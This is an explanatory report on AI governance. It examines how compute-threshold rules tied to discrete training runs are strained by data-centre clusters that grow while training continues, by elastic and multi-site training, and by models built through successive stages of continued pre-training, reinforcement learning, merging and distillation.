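# Growing compute clusters, continual training and the training run as a unit of AI oversight

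## What a training run is and why rules are tied to it

A training run is a planned stretch of computation in which a developer starts with a given set of model weights and adjusts them on data until it has the weights it wants. Since 2023 governments have written rules around such runs. Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and many use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the developer must take a precaution such as notifying an authority or testing the model. Some companies' safety policies also link their tests to growth in training computation. Such rules work best when a developer can say when a run begins, how large it will be and when it is over. Changes in how developers build computing clusters and train models have made all three harder to say.

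### Weights, stages and saved copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, software passes examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), these small changes produce most of what the model can do. The developer tests and releases the weights, so asking when training ends means asking when the weights stop changing.

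Developers train AI models in stages. The first, pre-training, exposes the model to a very broad body of text, images or other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which post-training then refines through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or that software can verify as correct, such as answers to mathematics problems. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. In practice the stages often overlap, and developers can keep a large model up to date with further fine-tuning, without repeating pre-training.

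Hardware fails often over such a long period. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training its Llama 3 model. Developers therefore save copies of the weights at intervals and restart from the latest one after a failure. They can also branch from a copy to try two kinds of post-training on the same base, or average several copies into a single model.

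Engineers call a stored copy of a model's weights a checkpoint. Writers on regulation use the same word for a moment when somebody must decide whether a project may go on. The two need not coincide, since a run can produce many copies that nobody reviews, and a regulator may want a decision before training starts. Clearer terms are "saved checkpoint" for the stored copy and "review point" for a moment when a rule or policy requires notice, a safety evaluation or a decision.

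### Counting the operations in a run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nearly all of them are operations on floating-point numbers, a computer's version of decimals, so the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make the chip's rating the car's speed. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

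For most large language models, a developer can estimate the total before training starts:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes through the network for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, takes about four.

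The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked case. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

At the A100's full speed, that is roughly 400 chips running for a week. Training rarely gets near full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20% and 60%. At 40% utilisation, the same run would need about 1,000 chips for a week. This is still a small run by current standards. The two best-known compute thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are about 130 and 1,300 times as high.

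The formula is an approximation that leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of each training text. For models that send each token through only part of the network, P should include only the parameters in use. These refinements seldom matter much at the scale of a threshold. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues give a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

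A more serious limitation is that the developer can calculate C in advance only after choosing P and D. If the developer plans to continue training for as long as it is worthwhile, D has not been chosen, so the formula can give a running total of C but can't predict its final value.

### From plan to release

The rules assume that a developer produces a frontier model by planning a run, reserving the chips, training, stopping, testing the result and then releasing it. Erben and colleagues break the first part of this sequence into steps and ask what a developer knows about the run's compute at each one.

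| Step | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | The most compute that could be available; an approximate parameter count |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | The model's design, rough size and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Better estimates, based on smaller trial runs |
| Commitment of chips | Up to 2 weeks before | The final configuration, and a high-confidence estimate |
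| Start of training | Day 0 | The first actual measurements |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final figure |

These timings are approximate and partly inferred from economics, because developers publish little about their internal schedules. A company about to spend a great deal of money on compute will almost certainly have planned the spending. Post-training, safety tests and release follow the last step in the table, though tests may also take place earlier.

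Each transition in this sequence is a convenient point for review. A regulator can ask for notice when the developer commits the chips, and for an evaluation once the weights are final. The number of reviews also looks manageable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international institutions, assumes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and "only once or twice a year". If so, a threshold burdens few firms, and it can prompt a risk assessment before a run begins. The paper adds that, until recently, governments learned about a new frontier model only when the company announced it, unless the company had chosen to tell them earlier.

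### The case for compute thresholds

The first compute threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. Other measures were possible, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that, as of January 2025, AI-specific thresholds had been based mainly on the amount of compute used in training. This has changed little since. In the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys, training compute triggers every threshold-based duty, and no such duty applies to inference, the computation a model uses to answer a request.

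Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for this choice. A regulator needs an early, cheap way to separate the few models that might cause large-scale harm from the many that almost certainly will not. Training compute suits the task because a developer can estimate it before training, when precautions such as protecting the weights from theft are still worth arranging. After training, the developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Outsiders can in principle check the figure too, because a cloud company can see how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

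Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so rules tied to compute leave out small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and those for a run of 10^26 about $70 million. Their estimates assume a rental price they called optimistic and exclude staff and experiments.

Most of the argument, however, depends on the link between compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in training and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails. The link also makes a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it without changing methods will generally end up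 with a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Better training methods weaken the link between compute and risk further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that improved algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so increasingly capable models can be trained below a fixed threshold.

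For this reason they wanted the threshold to serve only as an initial filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the safeguards required would depend on the results of the evaluation rather than the FLOP count. European law already treats large online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. A test of a model's capabilities would be a better guide to danger than compute, but it needs a trained model, so it cannot determine who should give notice before training.

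Parts of the case look weaker in light of later work. Outside verification is still mostly hypothetical. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking those figures. Developers may also be able to avoid thresholds more easily than Heim and Koessler supposed. *Beyond Training* discusses four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and spending more compute at inference. Both findings are reasons not to treat a low reported FLOP figure as proof that a model is safe to ignore. They are weaker objections to the narrower proposal of using thresholds as a first filter, which *Beyond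 Training* still recommends.

### Why they advised counting the large run

A threshold needs a rule about which operations count. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler instead advised regulators to measure only the large pre-training run.

Their first reason was that the scaling laws that justified using compute described performance as a function of pre-training compute, and no comparable evidence existed for total compute across stages. Fine-tuning also used too little compute to make much difference. It usually took about 1% as much as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Finally, developers and their customers fine-tune the same base model many times, so a rule that counted every round could require a new measurement, and perhaps a new report and evaluation,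 for each version.

Heim and Koessler accepted that this advice had a drawback, because post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They proposed that testers apply fine-tuning and other enhancements during evaluations to bring out the base model's full abilities, and repeat the tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounted to a new model family.

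The claim that post-training uses little compute soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. They admit that they probably would not have expected this a year earlier. The share varies considerably with the model and with what is counted. For the related R1-Zero, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning used compute equal to only 3.75% of pre-training compute, though it describes this kind of training as increasingly important. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly updates the weights of the final model. The worry about re-measurement remains, and it becomes harder to dismiss as the number of substantial stages grows.

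### When a run has no clear boundaries

In 2025 Erben and colleagues still regarded discrete training runs as the standard, but two practices could make runs less discrete. Developers add computing capacity in phases, so the available hardware can grow while a model is being trained. They also train in successive stages, starting new models from the weights of earlier ones, so the end of one stage may be the start of the next.

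A rule tied to a training run is harder to apply when the run has no clear start, size or end. Without a clear start, a duty to give advance notice has no obvious date. Erben and colleagues write that under continuous training, developers "lack a singular commitment moment". If the size is uncertain, a developer may not know that a model will cross a threshold until it has done so. If training does not end, an evaluator can test only the weights as they stand on a given day, and people may be using different weights a month later.

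## How computing clusters grow while training continues

Developers start using large data centres well before construction ends. A site planned for a million chips may open with an eighth of them and gain the rest over the following year, while a frontier training run usually lasts two to six months. A developer's available hardware can therefore double during a single run. The run itself grows only if the training software can add chips partway through and the developer has no better use for them.

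### Why data centres open in phases

A chip needs a building, electricity, cooling and a network before it can do any work, and builders deliver these at different speeds. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a well-documented case, a campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the site through satellite images, permits and company statements. Crews began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings in May 2024. Oracle started delivering racks of chips in June 2025, and Epoch estimates that the first building was fully operational by late September. At that point a 200-megawatt substation could power the first two buildings, but a one-gigawatt substation was incomplete and the third building had only some of its chillers. Waiting for the whole campus would have left the first 50,000 or so chips idle for more than a year.

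Other operators build in the same way. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* cover two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, that belong to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* cover two sites that Microsoft has linked into one network. Epoch AI compares sites with different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

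| Site | Estimated capacity in H100-equivalents | Epoch's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 25,000 (August 2024); 100,000 (September 2024); 200,000 (February 2025); 276,000 (July 2025) | None |
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 (October 2025); 556,000 (April 2026); 1,112,000 (June 2026) | 1,824,000 (February 2027) |
| Stargate Abilene | 127,000 (September 2025); 255,000 (December 2025); 509,000 (May 2026); 764,000 (September 2026); 1,019,000 (November 2026) | None |
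| Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 (October 2025); 769,000 (June 2026) | None |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 446,000 (April 2026) | 889,000 (February 2027); 4,528,000 (May 2028) |

A developer that began a three-month run at Colossus 2 in April 2026 would have seen the site double in size before the run ended. The two Fairwater sites grew from a combined 388,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.2 million in eight months. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

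Most of these figures are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, an estimate of a site's computing power supply falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Company statements support some of the steps. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, but the November figure is Epoch's extrapolation from the pace of construction. For Colossus 2, SpaceX's stock-market filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors, a second of the same size, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more.

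A cluster's computing capacity can fall as well as grow. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 fell to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, while SpaceXAI was replacing part of the cooling system, and recovered in November. Companies also change their plans. Epoch reports that OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and redirected the capacity to other locations, and Microsoft adopted a new nine-building design for part of the Wisconsin site after work on the old design had begun. A forecast of available compute made during infrastructure planning may therefore be quite inaccurate by the time training starts.

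### One fleet, many uses

A developer uses its fleet, meaning all the AI chips available to it across sites and purposes, to answer users' requests, run experiments and generate synthetic data as well as to train the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. Its estimates for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI range from 1.58 million down to 615,000. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development. Anthropic used a slightly larger share for development. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, and infers that it spent about $2.7 billion on inference.

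In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs, which produce the released models, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, including post-training. The estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Final runs accounted for about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year if inference is included, which Epoch AI puts at $1.8 billion.

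These estimates are shares of spending. The share of FLOP that goes to final runs is probably higher because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. The OpenAI figure also dates from before the company's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025. Even so, the estimates are low enough that a fleet's size is a poor guide to the size of any run on it.

Because training shares chips with experiments and with serving users, a developer can expand a run without building anything by moving chips over from those uses. Existing capacity also moves between companies. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1, which added the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, equal to nearly a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet five months earlier. Epoch AI observes that the build-out continued while growth in training compute slowed, so developers have more spare capacity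 relative to the size of their runs.

### How quickly a fleet reaches a threshold

The time a job needs to reach a compute threshold is the threshold divided by the job's speed:

t = T / (N × S × U)

Here T is the threshold in FLOP, N is the number of chips, S is the peak speed of one chip and U is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the job achieves. An H100's peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them reach 10^25 FLOP in

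10^25 / (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 253,000 seconds, or about 70 hours.

| H100-equivalents on one job | Comparable site | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Colossus 1, August 2024 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 70 hours | 29 days |
| 278,000 | Colossus 2, October 2025 | 25 hours | 10.5 days |
| 1,000,000 | Abilene, November 2026 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

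The assumption of 40% of peak is reasonable for a well-run job. In the Meta paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) measured about 450 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip on 98,000 H100s, which is 45% of peak. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% for pre-training by the Chinese companies. At 20%, every time in the table would double. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on these chips, could in principle halve the times.

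These are the shortest possible times, because they assume a whole site works on one job. But a developer no longer needs a whole site to reach 10^25 FLOP, since one per cent of a million-chip fleet, or 10,000 chips, can do it in 29 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month even before its capacity doubled. Runs that were once among the largest now fit within an experimental budget, which undermines the assumption that a company would cross a threshold only once or twice a year.

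How much advance notice a regulator gets depends largely on which event triggers the duty to notify. If a developer must give notice when it commits the chips, a faster cluster does little harm, because the regulator still learns of the run before training starts. A trigger based on the running total of compute is less reliable, mainly for runs that end just above the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a million H100-equivalents finishes 14 hours after crossing it, so a deadline of even a few days would expire after the weights were final. The largest runs leave more time. A 90-day run on the same chips performs about 3 × 10^27 FLOP and crosses the threshold on the third day, with 97% of the work still to come.

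Adding chips partway through a run has a similar effect. A run that started on 100,000 chips and gained another 900,000 after ten days would cross 10^26 operations on the twelfth day instead of the thirtieth. Its total compute would be no larger, because that depends on the number of parameters and training tokens (C ≈ 6PD), not the number of chips. A run that would otherwise have stayed under a threshold would therefore cross it only if the developer decided to train on more data than it had planned.

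### Restarting on more chips

A training job proceeds in steps, each of which processes one batch of data and updates the weights once. Developers usually divide the chips into groups called replicas. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model, which may be spread over thousands of chips, and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of the step, the replicas combine their gradients, which indicate how to change the weights, so that all copies of the model stay identical.

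Standard training software fixes the number of chips and the division of the model among them when the job starts. The usual way to change either, according to *DynaTrain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to stop the job, save a checkpoint, and start a new job that loads the checkpoint into a different layout. The checkpoint has to include the weights and the optimiser state, a set of running averages that determine the size of each update. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the whole training state comes to about 1.26 terabytes. Wang and colleagues found that re-dividing a model of that size could take two minutes, loading it another 30 seconds, and setting up the connections among just 32 chips nearly 30 seconds more.

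Restarting after a failure takes longer on larger clusters. On about 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to ten minutes to restart, including 200 seconds to open network connections. They estimate that a cluster of this size has a failure every 18 minutes, so a job that restarted completely each time would spend only 44% of its time training.

The time lost in a restart is a serious problem for reliability but almost none for planned growth, because a developer that adds a building to a run every two or three months loses perhaps ten minutes each time. Restarting from a saved checkpoint therefore lets a run grow as fast as data centres open, provided the training settings suit the larger job.

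### Adding and dropping chips without a restart

Elastic training lets a job gain or lose chips while it is running. Its main use at frontier scale is to survive failures. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training, in which all replicas update together, over several pods of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After each failure, the system dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the others, at about 97% of normal throughput. Each reconfiguration took tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time was spent on elastic reconfigurations and half on rare cases in which elasticity failed.

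Meta's system can remove and add back whole replicas during training. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s across four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192 chips each, then deliberately killed one replica. The other 11 kept training at full speed per chip. To rejoin, the twelfth copied the latest state from the working replicas while they trained on the next batch. It contributed a gradient of zero to that step, and the usual exchange of gradients brought it up to date, so the others did not have to wait for it to repeat the work.

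The paper calculates that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming each failure stalls the job for three minutes in total. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when the replica died and for another 100 seconds when it returned. Meta's engineers traced 90 seconds of this to two faults that they say they have fixed, but they had not repeated the test at full scale. Using the measured stalls instead gives about 72%. At the speed this cluster reached, a run would take 26 days to cross 10^26 FLOP with no failures, 33 days at 80% effective time and 59 days at 44%, so reliability can affect the date of a crossing as much as the number of chips does.

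On small clusters, researchers have gone further and resized jobs repeatedly and in both directions:

- *LiveR* (2026) reports 47 changes in the number of active chips over 24 hours, for a model with 14 billion parameters on a cluster of 32. The pauses added up to 7 minutes, against more than 130 with ordinary restarts.
- *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a job that grew from two servers to four after 20 steps, with no significant effect on the model's loss over the next 80.
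- Wang and colleagues changed the layout of a 70-billion-parameter model in under two seconds, and of a 235-billion-parameter model in 4.36 seconds.

Developers have everyday reasons to add chips to a training run already under way. Demand from users falls at night, which frees chips for training until the morning. In reinforcement learning, a job needs many chips to generate answers and then more to update the weights. Most systems that allow this are still research prototypes. *ElasWave* (2025) reports throughput gains of up to 1.6 times over an existing elastic system but describes its own system as being at a preliminary stage.

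### Training across several sites

A single site can hold only as many chips as its land and power supply allow. Microsoft gives this reason in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* for placing its second Fairwater site several states away from the first. A dedicated fibre-optic network connects the two sites. One manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Another executive, Mark Russinovich, argues that companies now need to train across regions and that nobody else had yet reached the scale at which the problem arises.

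By 2023, Google had combined chips in multiple data centres to train Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023). Google's report on Gemini 2.5 confirms that it continued the practice. Neither report gives the distances between the data centres. Meta's four buildings were close together. Microsoft has described its network's purpose but has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both Fairwater sites. Its engineering account, *Infinite scale* (2025), stresses that training now involves a range of workloads, from pre-training to synthetic data generation, which the network can assign to different places. A company could use the network heavily in that way without running one synchronous job across sites.

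Distance between chips adds delay and limits bandwidth. In Meta's network, a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. The chips running each replica of the model exchange data constantly, so Meta keeps them in one building and sends only the combined gradients between buildings. Google divided the work for Gemini Ultra in much the same way. A cluster arranged like this can grow one building at a time, because a new building can run whole replicas. Meta designed its network so that it could add buildings over time.

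Synchronous training at this scale loses some efficiency. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a history of the company's chips, reports a goodput (the rate of useful training progress, relative to a system that never fails) of 93% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale. All the sites must also finish each step before any can start the next, so one slow link delays every site.

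### Training with little communication

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", removes the need to exchange gradients at every step. It divides the chips into M groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps. The learners then compare how far their weights have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

In this formula, θ_old is the weights all the learners shared at the last exchange, and θ_m is learner m's current weights. A second optimiser treats the average movement Δ as a gradient, updates the shared weights and sends them back to the learners. Because the learners communicate once every H steps instead of after every step, total traffic falls by a factor of H. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which lowers peak demand on the network and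 lets training continue during transfers.

Both versions still need all the learners to keep pace. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement too. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights. It waits briefly for slow learners, then merges the updates it has received, giving more influence to learners that have processed more data. A learner that fails or arrives late copies the current state from another learner and joins in.

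In one experiment, the researchers directly tested growth during a run. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a fixed budget of data and FLOP, starting with four learners and adding up to 12 more at intervals to imitate spare capacity at night. With 12 extra learners available for half of the computation, training took 62% of the original time and the model's test scores hardly changed. Ordinary synchronous training with the same extra chips took 80%. With only one extra learner available, the new method still saved 10% of the time, while the synchronous job became 7% slower because bringing in distant chips added more time than it saved.

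The method also works with a mix of chip types, which is useful because a company rarely replaces all its hardware at once. The team combined two types of Google's TPU chips that ran at different speeds. Without the grace period, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With it, the score was 37.0 and no learner had to wait for another.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) simulates failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, using only about a thousand physical chips. Its method kept 88% of the simulated cluster doing useful work, compared with 58% for elastic synchronous training. The accompanying announcement reports that, in simulation, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth across eight data centres, compared with 198 for the conventional method. It also describes a real run, in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions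 of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This shows that long-distance training works on modest connections, which would make such a run harder for outsiders to detect. The model was still far smaller than frontier models, such as the trillion-parameter models that Meta's cluster can train. The paper compares the method with synchronous training only up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers expect the method to do relatively better as models grow, but they have not published a test at frontier scale.

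### What limits growth within a run

Batch size is the most basic limit. If every new replica adds its own data, the batch grows with the cluster, and beyond a certain size a larger batch improves each update very little. Developers can instead keep the batch constant and divide it among more chips. The researchers who doubled their job from two servers to four did this without changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. The loss curve then continues without disruption, but each chip has less to compute between exchanges and spends more of its time communicating.

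A developer that lets the batch size change should also adjust the learning rate. Salpekar and colleagues tested this with a shrinking batch, when replicas dropped out. Scaling the rate by the square root of the fraction of replicas still working gave smoother training than scaling it in direct proportion. Removing up to three replicas for thousands of steps caused some fluctuation but no distinguishable loss of final quality. These tests used 256 chips and models that use 3 billion parameters at a time. The researchers ran the full-scale job only once, briefly, and acknowledge that it is questionable whether small-scale results carry over.

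The compute used for a training run grows in large steps because each new replica has to hold the entire model in memory. On Meta's cluster, the smallest useful addition was 8,192 chips. Model size is a further constraint, since the developer chose it to suit the hardware and data it expected at the outset. Extra chips let the run finish sooner or train on more data, but they do not by themselves add parameters to the model. A developer whose capacity has just doubled may prefer to finish the current run on its original chips and use the new ones for experiments, for customers, or to start a larger model. The low share of compute that goes to final runs suggests that these other uses are substantial.

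Perhaps for this reason, no published account of frontier training describes a run that grew well beyond the hardware it started with. The growth of clusters is much better documented. Google and Meta describe jobs that shrink after a failure and then return to their original size. The closest hint of growth comes from Colossus 1, where xAI reported in February 2025 that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, five months after the site had only 100,000. It did not say whether any of those jobs had begun on fewer. Developers have what they need to expand a run, and restarting one takes little time, so some developer may well have done it without saying so.

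### What identifies a run when the hardware changes

A regulator could not track a training run for long by tying it to a site or a set of chips. Gemini 2.5's training run lost and regained chips several times an hour, and the chips at Colossus 1 moved from one company's models to another's within weeks. Tracking the software process would work no better, because it ends and begins again every time a developer restarts from a saved checkpoint.

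When the hardware changes, the job keeps its training state, which consists of the weights, the optimiser state, the number of steps completed and the position in the training data. Meta's system records that position at every step, so a recovering replica neither skips nor repeats data. In *LiveR*, the loss after a live change of hardware layout exactly matched that of an undisturbed job, which means that both were doing the same computation on different arrangements of chips. Under a rule that counts training compute, a hardware change partway through therefore does not create a new run, and the developer only has to add together the operations performed before and after it.

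Decoupled training complicates this slightly, since the learners hold different versions of the weights at any given moment. The syncer still maintains one authoritative copy, which is the version an evaluator would need to test. It also keeps a global count of steps, and training stops when the count reaches a number the developer set beforehand, so a run can have a definite planned end even if hardware is added and removed along the way.

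The training state alone is not enough to tell where one run stops and another starts. A developer can load last month's checkpoint onto the same chips, with the same optimiser state, and begin training on new data for a new purpose. In the technical record, this could look just like a restart after a failure. Only the developer's plan distinguishes the two cases, and the developer can extend that plan.

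## How frontier models are trained in successive stages

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released at least seven versions of its main Kimi model between July 2025 and July 2026, but it probably trained only two of them from scratch. It made most of the others by further training existing weights. Other developers work in much the same way. Each stage of training usually has its own plan, so training can still be divided into individual runs, but a released model may now result from a dozen of them.

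### More training on new data

A developer that wants to add a lot of knowledge to a model can resume large-scale training on new data, which is known as continued pre-training. Moonshot AI originally pre-trained its K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Six months later it released a successor, built by training the K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to the page that accompanies the weights, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The second stage was thus almost as large as the first. The successor's technical report, also called *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls this stage simply "pre-training", so an outsider can't tell from that term alone whether training started from new weights.

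Mid-training sits between pre-training and post-training. It uses a smaller amount of selected data, such as mathematics, code or long documents, and often increases the context length, the amount of text a model can process at once. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, gives the size of each stage. General pre-training used 17.5 trillion tokens, with a context of about 8,000 tokens. Yandex then used 50 billion tokens to extend the context to 32,000, another 240 billion to extend it to 256,000, and 280 billion on reasoning. These later stages used only 3% of the total. Yandex chose the settings for these stages by experiment, and used most of the extension tokens on the longer context after finding that extra training at 32,000 helped little. A developer that chooses settings this way may not know at the start of pre-training how large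 the later stages will be.

Developers can also reuse part of an earlier model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started from selected weights of its predecessor, Solar Open 1, even though its architecture had changed. A new architecture is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a model was trained from scratch.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and merging

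Reinforcement learning has no natural end, because the model produces its own training examples by attempting each task many times. A developer can continue as long as scores improve and useful tasks remain.

A developer can also repeat reinforcement learning in rounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of open models unrelated to Kimi K2. When its developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics to the smallest model, the variety in its answers collapsed, which leaves a model little to learn from with this method. They instead trained it on mathematics, then code, then mathematics, then code again. They then trained two specialists in parallel from the last checkpoint, one for following instructions and one for science and technical subjects, and merged them.

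The merging method, task arithmetic, treats what each specialist learned as a movement away from the weights they all started with:

θ_merged = θ_0 + Σ λ_i × (θ_i − θ_0)

Here θ_0 denotes the shared starting weights, θ_i the weights of specialist i, and λ_i how much of that specialist's change from θ_0 to include. The calculation takes almost no compute. Some companies already merge models routinely. Erben and colleagues cite Llama 3, where Meta merged parallel branches of training, as an example.

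Distillation combines specialists by training instead of averaging. A student model learns to imitate the outputs of one or more teachers. In the version that DeepSeek used for its V4 models, the student writes an answer, and at each token the teachers supply the probabilities they would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces

L = Σ w_i × D_KL(π_student ‖ π_i)

where π_i is the probabilities from teacher i, w_i is the importance given to that teacher, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company trained a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then distilled more than ten of these experts into one model. This replaced the joint round of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used for the previous generation,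 so much of the work behind the released model took place in weights that the company did not release as its final product. Rules for counting training compute have to decide what to do with that work.

Moonshot followed a similar plan for Kimi K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. The methods also work together at small scale. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model, with about a billion parameters, took twelve stages to finish: pre-training, three phases of mid-training, four rounds of reinforcement learning, two specialists, a merge and, after the merge, distillation.

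### A schedule that lets training continue

A high learning rate makes large changes to the weights, which gives fast progress but keeps the weights overshooting the best values. Lowering the rate near the end of training lets them settle, and the model's loss falls noticeably. A developer therefore has to decide when to lower it.

For years the usual choice was a cosine schedule, which after a short warm-up lowers the rate along a smooth curve:

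η(t) = η_min + ½ × (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here η(t) is the learning rate at step t, and T is the total number of steps. Because the formula includes T, the length of the run affects the rate at almost every step. If a developer stops halfway, the model has not settled. Continuing past T requires raising the rate again, which temporarily undoes some of the progress.

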